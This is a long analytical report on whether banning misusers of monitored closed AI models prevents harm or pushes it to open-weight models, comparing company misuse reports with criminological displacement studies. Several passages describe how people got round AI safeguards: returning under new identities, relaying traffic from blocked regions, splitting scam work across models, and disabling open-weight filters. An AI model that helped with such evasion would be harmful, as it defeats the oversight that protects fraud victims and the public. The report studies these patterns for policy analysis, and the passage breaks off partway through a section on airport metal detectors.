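# Does monitoring closed AI models prevent malicious use or move it elsewhere?

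## What would it mean for monitoring to move misuse rather than prevent it?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run AI models on their own servers and monitor how people use them. When they find someone using a model for fraud, hacking or covert propaganda, they usually close the account. This may reduce fraud, or fraudsters may just switch to another tool. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement, which means that blocking one opportunity for crime moves it elsewhere. The possibility of displacement matters more now that anyone can download capable models that no company monitors.

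Take a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A network in Cambodia, probably in or around the city of Poipet, used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate messages to victims and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated, banned the accounts, passed technical indicators to other companies and to the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to come back. The scammers' own messages suggested hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. Nor does it report what the network did next. The people running it could have:

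- given up this kind of fraud;
- returned to ChatGPT, or to a rival service, through a new, bought or stolen account (re-entry);
- downloaded a model and carried on with that (tool switching);
- split the work, leaving the innocent-looking parts to a watched model and the rest to a more permissive one;
- gone back to human translators, copied scripts and stolen photographs.

Companies' own reports document some forms of displacement better than others. A provider can easily see banned users return to its service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese firm Alibaba was using to harvest Claude's answers as training material. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The same report gives a clear case of work split among models. A China-based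 studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the fake partners, a small model from another company suggested replies for hired workers to send, and a third model made the pictures. The studio had divided the work before anyone banned it, so a ban by one provider would have left the other parts running.

People blocked from using a model can always fall back on older methods. Romance fraud, for example, is far older than chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

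Giving up is hard to tell apart from tool switching. After a company bans a fraudster, it sees the same thing whether they have quit or downloaded a model to use instead. Activity on the account stops, and nobody opens another.

### Why only closed models can be watched centrally

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone may download, sometimes along with the training data and code. The distinction that matters for monitoring is whether a model is closed, so that users can reach it only through its developer's or a partner's service, or open-weight, so that they can download the weights and run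 the model on any suitable hardware.

Every request to a closed model goes through computers that the provider or its partner controls, and comes from an account with a history and usually a means of payment. The provider can therefore inspect traffic, link accounts and cut users off. A downloaded open-weight model can run without sending anything back to its developer. Developers can publish safety filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can trivially disable them. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading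 more than three million times a month.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that once an open-weight model is released, its developer can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace misuse to its source. It adds that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and adapt, so at the frontier the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Open-weight models also tend to lag closed ones by several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

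In practice, the distinction between monitored closed models and unmonitored open ones is not always clear. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could choose to monitor them. Providers of closed models also don't see everything. Some of the users in Anthropic's 2026 report used a partner service that keeps no record of conversations, which hid what they were asking.

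### How misuse monitoring works

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in the company's procedure: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. One of the company's biology cases from 2026 went through nearly all of them.

Programs called classifiers automatically score requests and answers for signs of harm. Leads also come from other companies' tips and public reporting. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. If the process had ended there, Anthropic would have withheld one answer without learning anything about who wanted it.

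Human investigators then looked into the request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, by routing their traffic through computers in the United States. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm, and the case is as much about evading controls as about malice. The company banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other affected AI developers. It also uses such findings to improve its classifiers and account checks, so that similar attempts are easier to catch.

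The platform's operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had rerouted the platform's biology requests to models with looser safeguards. One round of enforcement therefore led to both re-entry and displacement. Anthropic describes the substitute models only as more permissive, so the case doesn't show that the requests moved to open-weight models.

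Human investigation matters because a single conversation often shows no sign of misuse. On the dating apps, the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. The deception became clear only from the pattern across accounts, in which more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks.

Anthropic may warn or suspend users, and its strongest sanction is a ban, which users can appeal. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals, of which about 1,000 succeeded. These figures don't measure how many criminals were stopped, because they cover violations of every kind and one offender can hold many accounts, as the Alibaba case shows. The case reports are detailed, but Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel activity, so readers can't use them to work out how often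 banned users return.

### The forms displacement can take

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police analysts, lists five forms of displacement: offenders may change the time, place, target, method or type of their offending. Many criminologists add a sixth, in which new offenders take up the opportunity that others have lost. The Center prefers to call this replacement, since the original offender has not moved. Victims are no better off, so any assessment of a ban's effects should include replacement. Each form has a plausible counterpart in the misuse of AI.

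| What changes | Example with AI models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A scam crew lies low after a wave of bans and resumes when checks seem looser | Hypothetical |
| Place | Staff at Zhipu (Z.AI) give up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turn to closed models whose safeguards they judge weaker | Observed by Anthropic |
| Target | A crew that has lost its translation tool drops foreign victims and defrauds people who speak its own language | Hypothetical |
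| Method | A platform operator sends requests that Claude would refuse to a more permissive model | Observed by Anthropic |
| Offence | A network moves from romance fraud to demands for invented police fines | OpenAI often sees scammers change schemes, but does not link this to bans |
| Offender | A seller of AI-written scam messages loses access, and a rival takes over the customers | Hypothetical |

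Tool switching is best classed as displacement in method, because the offender commits the same crime with a different tool. It also resembles displacement in place, since the activity moves from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. But it differs in measurement, because researchers can count burglaries in the next street after a police operation, while no one counts frauds committed with downloaded models.

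Offenders may not take a substitute just because one is available. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd presented the view that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, and so shift only if the alternative offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. Early critics of crime prevention tended to assume that offenders would take an available substitute, because they thought crime came from criminal dispositions, which a new lock or camera doesn't change.

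At least one AI case fits the second view better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used virtual private networks to reach ChatGPT and wrote propaganda with it about American technology policy. Chinese open-weight models were available to them, and Chinese law enforcement favours those models in its own strategy for such operations. OpenAI says it cannot tell why the groups chose an American product. They took some trouble to use a closed model when they had a substitute, but the case does not show what they did after losing access to ChatGPT.

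### Diffusion of benefits, and displacement that still does some good

A measure can also reduce crime at places, at times, among people or in types of offence that it did not directly cover. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect diffusion of benefits. In their clearest example, the operator of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England put working cameras on two buses and dummies on three. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the schoolchildren responsible did not know which buses had cameras. Similarly, a fraudster who hears about bans at one AI company might assume that every chatbot is monitored in the same way and avoid services that check very little.

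Displacement can be partial. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a police operation cuts 100 crimes in one area while 50 more occur in a comparison area. Half of the 100 crimes have moved, but there are still 50 fewer overall. Even if every offender carries on, the new offences may do less damage than the old ones would have. Criminologists call this benign displacement.

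Anthropic's 2026 report describes a similar case. A researcher working on bird flu adapted to mammals used only two of the company's weakest models over several weeks, because classifiers on the stronger ones block that kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given. The company is judging its own safeguards, and the shift was between its own models. But a scam crew that ends up with a slower or clumsier downloaded model would also get less help.

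Displacement can also make matters worse (malign displacement). A fraudster who uses a closed model leaves records that the provider can share with WhatsApp or the police. If a ban drives the fraudster to a private copy of an open-weight model, the frauds may continue, but the provider will have no new records to share.

Monitoring can displace misuse and still prevent some of it. Suppose a crew can defraud 100 people a month with a closed model, 70 with an open-weight model and 40 with no AI. If the closed model's provider bans the crew and it switches to the open-weight model, the ban prevents 30 frauds a month. Crediting the ban with all 100 would ignore the frauds the crew still commits, while crediting it with none would ignore that the open-weight model is less effective. The gap between the closed model and no AI, 60 frauds a month, matches Anthropic's definition of uplift (the extra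 harm done with AI compared with none), but it overstates the ban's effect because the crew's next-best option was the open-weight model. If the crew instead buys a new account after a week, the ban prevents only the frauds it misses because of the lost week and the expense of the account.

Answering the question therefore requires comparing total harm with monitoring to total harm without it, with open-weight models and older methods available in both cases. The total has to include harm by fraudsters who never tried a closed model because they expected a ban, and who therefore don't appear in counts of banned accounts. It also has to include whatever banned users do afterwards with other tools. No study has yet measured how much misuse moves from one AI model to another. A provider can count the accounts it closes and some of the banned users who return, but the rest of the comparison must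 for now be inferred from other kinds of crime and from how difficult or expensive switching would be.

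## How often does blocking crime in one place push it to another?

Researchers have evaluated hundreds of attempts to prevent crime with locks, cameras, street closures and extra patrols. Many of these evaluations checked whether the crime moved elsewhere, and most of those found no sign that it had. When some crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction. How far these findings apply to AI models depends on why offenders did not move, since some of the reasons apply only to physical places.

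In a 1994 review of the evidence, Hesseling traces the five forms of displacement introduced earlier to a 1976 classification by Thomas Reppetto. Many criminologists once expected blocked crime to move elsewhere. According to Barnes, the pessimists believed that displacement was inevitable, because something close to compulsion drives offenders, and that it made prevention pointless, because total crime would not fall. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view, since it treats crime like water that finds another way out when someone plugs a leak.

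In *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981), Gabor pointed out that evaluators had neglected displacement and that the few studies of it had many methodological problems.

### What makes one crime a substitute for another

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, replied to the hydraulic view by asking what a particular crime offers an offender and what it demands. They called these features choice-structuring properties: the opportunities, costs and benefits that come with one kind of crime and that an offender weighs when choosing it. For thefts of cash, the properties they list include:

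- how many targets there are, and how easy they are to reach;
- whether the offender knows the method;
- the likely takings;
- the skill, planning, equipment and time required;
- whether the job needs accomplices, or someone to buy stolen goods;
- whether the offender must confront the victim;
- the physical danger, the chance of arrest and the likely punishment;
- whether the offender finds the act morally acceptable.

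Suppose a railway station installs cameras and a pickpocket can no longer work there. Mugging would also bring in cash from strangers, but it doesn't use a pickpocket's skill, requires a willingness to threaten people and carries a heavier sentence. Insurance fraud involves no confrontation, but it takes paperwork and the money arrives weeks later, which is too late for someone who needs it tonight. Picking pockets on buses would be a much closer match. On this theory, if we know only that the pickpocket wants money, we can predict little about what they will do next. We also need to know which of the remaining crimes have similar properties, and which properties this offender cares about.

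The theory also predicts where displaced crime will go. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, offenders who adapt will tend to make the easiest change first, so they will choose places, targets and methods close to the ones they used before.

Britain's experience with steering-column locks shows how much the available substitute matters. In 1970 it began to require the locks on new cars. New cars' share of car thefts fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves switched to older cars without the locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least in the short run. Older cars were an easy substitute because they were parked on the same streets and thieves already knew how to steal them.

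The second case comes from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, reports that researchers looked for a rise in a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have turned to and found no evidence of one. Unlike the steering locks, the procedures seem to have left no equally convenient way to commit the same crime.

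Offenders also differ in how badly they want to continue. Guerette expects career criminals, people paying for an addiction and those who depend on the money to look hardest for another way to offend, and opportunists to give up more readily. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had taken up the work because it was an easy way to make money, and gave it up once it became harder and riskier. In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity when something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

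### What the largest review counted

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime to make it harder, riskier or less rewarding. Typical measures include better locks, burglar alarms, cameras and controls on who may enter a building. These measures resemble AI safeguards more than ordinary policing does, because identity checks and automatic filters also limit the opportunity to offend but leave the offender free.

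Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations from the 102 evaluations, and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Guerette's guide breaks the figures down by form, with a total of 572 observations.

| What offenders might have changed | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
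| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All forms | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26% is the share of observations consistent with displacement, though people often quote it as the share of crime that moves. Each observation was a single check, within one evaluation, for one way in which crime might have shifted, so an evaluation of burglary and car crime in two neighbouring districts could contribute several. Two reviewers independently recorded only whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a project that pushed 5% of its burglaries into the next street counted the same as one that pushed out 90%. Guerette warns that many of the underlying studies had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, and that a few gave no data to support their findings.

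The near-tie between displacement and diffusion also depends heavily on the checks of neighbouring places, the only type where diffusion was clearly ahead. The other four rows total 300 checks, with displacement in 28% and diffusion in 17%. The review contains just 49 checks for changes of method, the form closest to tool switching. Displacement appeared in 11 of them and diffusion in 6. These are too few cases to support a firm rate, but they give no reason to expect that benefits will usually spread.

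Earlier reviewers had reached similar conclusions from fewer studies. John Eck's 1993 review covered 33 studies, only three of which reported substantial displacement. Hesseling found no evidence of displacement in 22 of 55 studies. In the other 33, some crime moved, but less than the measure had prevented.

### Measuring how much moved

To find out how much crime moved, researchers need to compare the rise next door with the fall in the treated area, and to allow for whatever was happening to crime generally. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a formula for this, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from three areas: A, where the measure was in force; B, the surrounding area into which crime might move; and C, a comparison area that the measure should not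 affect. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C removes the general trend, so if crime fell by a tenth everywhere, neither bracket would change.

In an invented example, burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in A, rise from 50 to 58 in B, and stay at 100 in C. The top of the fraction is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, and the bottom is 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40. The quotient is therefore −0.2, which means that the rise in B, the surrounding area, offsets a fifth of the fall in A. The measure removes 40 burglaries from A but moves 8 of them to B, so it prevents 32 overall.

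The formula makes sense only if crime in A fell relative to C. If it did not, the crime-prevention measure displaced nothing, and a rise in B must have some other cause. A quotient of −1 means displacement cancelled the whole gain, and a quotient below −1 means the measure left A and B worse off overall. A positive quotient points to diffusion, and a quotient above 1 means B gained more than A.

Guerette's guide describes a project in Lancashire, England, where police and their partners combined enforcement, better lighting and fencing, and work with young people in a deprived neighbourhood. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. Relative to the comparison area, these counts imply that the benefit in the surrounding area was about 0.26 times as large as the benefit in the target area, although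 the guide gives this quotient as 0.411.

Most evaluators don't collect the data needed to compare how much crime moved with how much it fell in the target area. Guerette and Bowers could make this comparison in only 13 of the 102 evaluations they reviewed. In those 13, spatial displacement, where it occurred, tended to be smaller than the reduction, and diffusion, in which crime also falls nearby, was somewhat more likely than displacement.

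### What happened around police operations

A second body of research covers policing concentrated on small areas, including hot-spot policing, in which officers focus on the few streets or addresses where crime clusters. Guerette and Bowers left out evaluations of targeted police tactics, so this evidence is largely separate from theirs.

*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies. The original researchers reported some spatial displacement in 39% of the studies and none in 55%. A meta-analysis combined the 16 studies that had crime counts for a treated area, a surrounding area and a control area.

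For each area they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the change in crime there with the change in the control area. A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control. In the invented example above, the treated area would have a ratio of 1.67 and the surrounding area 0.86.

Some studies reported several figures, for different crimes or different neighbouring areas, so the reviewers calculated one average from the least favourable figures and another from the most favourable. For the treated areas, the average ratios were 1.15 and 1.39, meaning crime was 13% to 28% lower than expected from the control areas. For the surrounding areas, the ratios were 1.04 and 1.14, or 4% to 12% lower, and only the 1.14 was statistically distinguishable from no change. Even so, large-scale displacement into the surrounding areas should have pushed their ratios below 1.

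Five of the sixteen studies assigned extra policing to places at random, which makes it less likely that other differences between the places explain the result. The surrounding areas in these five studies averaged 1.15, which again suggests diffusion, though the lower end of the margin of error was barely above 1.

Later reviews drew on more studies. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 studies containing 78 tests, and found that where researchers had measured effects on nearby areas, the benefits tended to spread to them. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) examined 43 studies of measures covering areas larger than hot spots, and also found that displacement was not the usual outcome.

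Most of these researchers set out to learn whether crime fell in the treated area, and checked neighbouring areas as a secondary question. Weisburd et al. (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe their experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, as the first attempt they knew of to treat displacement as a primary outcome. They chose one site with a high concentration of drug and violent crime and another with a busy prostitution market. Police worked intensively at both sites but kept the extra effort out of the neighbouring areas, where the researchers would look for displaced crime.

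*Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) concluded that drug dealing and prostitution had not simply shifted to the adjoining streets, and that conditions there had improved. The study used more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each in the target and neighbouring areas, along with interviews and fieldwork with people in the two markets. It did not rely on police records, which can change merely because officers are paying more attention.

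This is the most direct test of the idea that crime moves round the corner, and its results went against it. But the study covered two street markets in one city and measured movement over a very short distance. Some of the offenders interviewed had also changed their methods while staying where they were. Counts of activity on nearby streets are poorly suited to detecting that kind of change.

Street markets may also be unusually hard to move. Competing offenders often control the alternative sites, as Guerette notes, so a dealer who moves to someone else's corner risks a fight.

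### Why researchers might have missed displacement

Researchers can find displacement only where they look for it. In the invented example, 8 burglaries moved into the surrounding area. Suppose another 12 had moved, one to each of 12 distant neighbourhoods. Displacement would then have cancelled half the gain, but the quotient would still be −0.2, because the formula counts only area B. One extra burglary in a neighbourhood would be impossible to distinguish from normal variation. Using a much larger area B might not help, because the extra crimes would be a tiny fraction of a large and variable total.

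It is even harder to see when offenders switch to a different type of crime. A burglar who takes up shoplifting disappears from the burglary figures, and most shoplifting goes unreported. Guerette says internet fraud could also hide displacement, because it is difficult to detect. Criminologists' figures on displacement may therefore be least reliable for crimes like internet fraud, where AI models are most obviously useful.

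Displacement may also emerge slowly, as offenders learn a new method or find new accomplices. Most evaluators stop measuring within two years, so they could miss it.

Other errors can make blocking crime look less effective than it is. Evaluators have checked for displacement more often than for diffusion, the spread of benefits beyond the targeted area. Over half of the 44 policing studies left it unclear whether benefits had spread, mainly because nobody had checked, while only 7% left displacement unclear. A simple count of crimes also overstates the harm from displacement when offenders switch to less harmful crimes.

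Arrests may explain part of the improvement that the policing studies found in nearby areas, because someone in custody cannot commit burglaries in the next street. Bowers and colleagues could not rule this out, but they think arrests are unlikely to be the main reason, since the review of locks, cameras and similar measures found much the same pattern with few arrests involved. This matters for AI because closing an account, unlike an arrest, leaves the owner free to try something else.

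These weaknesses make it difficult to say how much crime usually moves, but they are a weak defence of the hydraulic view. If offenders nearly always replaced a blocked crime with the most similar one available, researchers should have found large increases in the same crimes on neighbouring streets, where they looked hardest, but they seldom did. The hydraulic view could still be right only if offenders regularly skipped the easiest alternatives and chose ones that nobody was measuring.

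### Which findings apply to software

Some of the reasons street offenders stay put do not apply online. Criminologists expect displacement to become less likely with distance from the places an offender knows, a pattern they call familiarity decay. An unfamiliar district takes effort to reach, and an offender there does not know the exits or who might be watching. Someone who loses access to a closed model can download an open one without travelling.

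Opportunities on the street are also uneven. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives the example of an industrial area that empties after closing time. If its owners add fences, good locks and automatic lighting, thieves may find nothing equally easy within reach. Bowers and colleagues take the lack of displacement as a sign that crime opportunities generally cluster in this way. They argue that if opportunities were spread evenly, offenders could easily go elsewhere and much more crime would move. Downloadable models are closer to being evenly spread, since the same file is available everywhere at any hour. By this reasoning, people blocked from one AI tool should switch to another more often than street offenders move to another street.

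A burglar who moves to an unfamiliar neighbourhood usually runs a greater risk of getting caught, but a fraudster who switches to a downloaded model may run a smaller one, because the model can be used in private. It also takes a burglar time to get to know a district, and that knowledge is hard to pass on, whereas one person who has got a model running can write instructions for thousands of others.

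Still, distance may explain less of the street evidence than it seems to. If travel were the main obstacle, projects that covered larger areas should have displaced less crime, because offenders would have had to go further. Bowers and colleagues compared small, medium and large projects and found little difference. The surrounding areas averaged 1.08, 1.08 and 1.05 respectively. This is weak evidence, because only three of the sixteen studies covered small projects, but it fits the view that many offenders give up for reasons unrelated to the journey.

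Those other reasons could well apply to AI. A casual offender may not think the crime is worth more effort. Learning a new tool takes time, during which the offender commits fewer crimes. The replacement also has to provide what the offender wanted from the original. For the Cambodian romance scammers described earlier, it would matter whether the replacement writes fluently in the victims' languages and forges convincing documents, how much each conversation costs, how much skill it takes to set up the software, and how likely someone is to pass evidence to the police. Making a model free to download removes one cost but doesn't change the other factors.

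The 26% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many banned users switch to open-weight models. It counts checks, not people, nearly half of those checks concern geography, and none involves a tool that anyone can copy for free. Cornish and Clarke's approach is more useful here because it involves comparing how well each model does the job and how much effort it takes. If an open-weight model does the same job with little extra effort, a ban on a closed model may resemble Britain's steering locks, which protected new cars while thieves took the old ones. If the substitute is noticeably worse or harder to use, the result may be closer to the Swedish cheque fraud case, with some of the people who lose access stopping.

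## What happened when other tools and online services were restricted?

Studies of streets and buildings reveal little about what offenders do when the next-best tool is a few clicks away. Five other cases are more comparable because people lost one way of doing something but still had others. Police shut down websites that sold cyberattacks and online markets that sold drugs, a drug company altered a widely abused painkiller, airports installed metal detectors, and Reddit acted against two toxic communities.

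### Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription usually costs $10 to $20, and customers need almost no technical skill. Some are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like a closed AI model, a booter runs on someone else's computers and lets unskilled people do things they otherwise couldn't.

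*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how the number of denial-of-service attacks changed after police actions between 2016 and 2019. Most of the data came from honeypots, decoy servers that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic and that record the intended victim. The researchers fitted a model of the trend and seasonal variation to the weekly counts, then added a term for each period when attacks fell well below the prediction. After an FBI operation in December 2018 that seized 15 web addresses and led to three arrests, attacks ran about 32% below the expected level for ten weeks (the term was −0.393 on a log scale, and e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

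The researchers looked for dips in attacks first and matched them to police actions afterwards, so some matches could be chance. The differences between countries make that less likely. For example, after arrests at a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but showed no clear change in Russia, where the operators faced less risk of extradition. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used separate data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found that the December 2018 operation reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

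After the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, many customers moved to the ones still running. The third large booter ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

The longest drop in attacks followed a restriction on advertising that closed no booters. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised. Attacks ran 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, presumably because customers had lost the place where they found and compared sellers.

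Four weeks earlier, someone had posted the source code of Mirai, software for building a network of hijacked devices that can attack a target directly, on the same forum. Once the code was public, nobody could stop people from copying it, which makes it the closest parallel to an open-weight model among the five cases. Within three weeks, a Mirai network had caused outages at Twitter, PayPal and Netflix. But the attacks that Collier and colleagues counted fell when the forum section closed, so the free software apparently did not replace the paid service for most ordinary customers. The honeypots may overstate the fall, because they record only attacks that bounce off other servers and would have missed anyone who switched to Mirai.

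In a larger operation that began in December 2022, police took down 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then working. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack data, web traffic estimates and records of everyone who visited the seized addresses. Of the 48 sites, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and most kept nearly the same name. But they drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than before.

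Attacks fell by 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. Those figures may overstate the effect of the police action, since attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over some of the customers, or that people turned to other services and methods. They could not tell from their data whether the recovery came from old customers who found a new supplier or from new customers who replaced them.

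In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and none of the four datasets shows a clear drop in attacks. Vu and colleagues think the first wave of seizures may have driven out the less committed operators and left those who were harder to discourage. In a 2025 blog post about the research, *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper), they argue that it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals.

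Many of the customers seem to have been casual. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Three-quarters of the visiting internet addresses tried just one of the seized booters. An earlier episode, which Collier and colleagues recount, shows how much a small inconvenience can matter to such customers. PayPal closed the accounts of booters, including one called vDOS, which began taking Bitcoin instead. Only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, though some of the others may have gone to a rival rather than given up.

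The substitutes in this case, except for Mirai, were hosted services that police could also seize. These services resemble a rival chatbot, or a website that rents out an open-weight model, more than a model running on the user's own computer.

### Darknet drug markets

Darknet markets are hidden websites where people buy drugs and other illegal goods, usually with Bitcoin. Because Bitcoin transactions are public, researchers can follow some traders from one market to the next.

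*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) examines 24 market closures between 2011 and 2019, some by police and others by operators who stole their customers' money. The closures mainly affected people who traded little, while very active users quickly moved to another market.

Evidence on particular police operations is less consistent. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* cites an analysis which found that Operation Onymous in 2014 affected drug supply and demand but not prices. It also cites a study of 12 markets which found that the effect of police takedowns was mixed at best.

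In 2017, Operation Bayonet took down AlphaBay, then the largest darknet market. Vu and colleagues recount that many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. The police had predicted that displaced users would go there.

*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) groups traders by whether they used the markets, dealt directly with one another, or did both. The number of sellers in every group fell sharply after Operation Bayonet. Most groups recovered, but the number who sold on several markets at once stayed low. Buyers who only dealt directly were less affected than those who used the markets, probably because their trade had no central operator for the police to shut down.

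That kind of direct trading is the part of the case most similar to using a downloaded model. However, a buyer still needs a trustworthy seller, and a stranger offering drugs may be a fraudster or a police officer. Someone running a model on their own computer doesn't need a trading partner. The ordinary markets are a weaker parallel because each new one gives the police another target.

### OxyContin and heroin

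In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin, its long-acting opioid painkiller, with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, to stop people from snorting or injecting it. People could still abuse it by swallowing the pills. According to a *Protocol* for research on overdoses in an American health system, abuse of the drug declined after the change and then levelled off.

Heroin was a close substitute because it acts on the body in a similar way. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* summarises a study by Cicero and colleagues of people entering treatment for opioid dependence between July 2009 and March 2012. After the new pills appeared, the share of these patients using the long-acting painkiller fell and the share using heroin rose.

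Patients entering treatment are not typical of everyone who misused OxyContin, and comparing dates cannot prove that the new pills caused the change. According to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*, heroin became cheaper, purer and more plentiful in the same years. Some research reviewed in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* dates the move to heroin to before 2010.

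Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) partly addressed this difficulty by comparing American states. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse of the old pills had been most common, as we would expect if the new pills pushed people towards heroin. A nationwide fall in heroin prices would not by itself produce that pattern, though heroin supplies might have grown faster in the same states.

Most people with a prescription never faced this choice. Only a small proportion appear to go on to heroin, according to *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, and the risk is concentrated among people who misuse the pills, particularly by inhaling or injecting them. The new formulation made the pills harder to misuse in these ways, so this group had the strongest reasons to look for something else.

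People who switched to heroin were probably worse off, because a pill contains a known dose while street heroin varies in strength. After 2013, dealers also increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, which is far more potent. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* concludes that limits on prescription opioids largely succeeded in reducing overdoses from those drugs, but may have diverted people with untreated addictions to heroin and fentanyl. Counting only OxyContin overdoses would have made the new pill look like a success, because it would have left out overdoses among people who switched to other drugs.

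Heroin is like an open-weight model in that the company that restricted the original product had no power over the alternative. But heroin users must find and pay a dealer each time, whereas a downloaded model costs little more than the computing power to run it. Few people depend on an AI model as they might on an opioid, so fraudsters probably have a weaker motive to switch and are more sensitive to cost.

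### Metal detectors and other terrorist attacks

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, hijackers had seized more than 16 aircraft per quarter worldwide.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which models several types of attack together, so that a change in one can help explain a change in another. Earlier researchers had mostly modelled each type alone, so they could see a fall in hijackings but not whether terrorists had switched to other types of attack.

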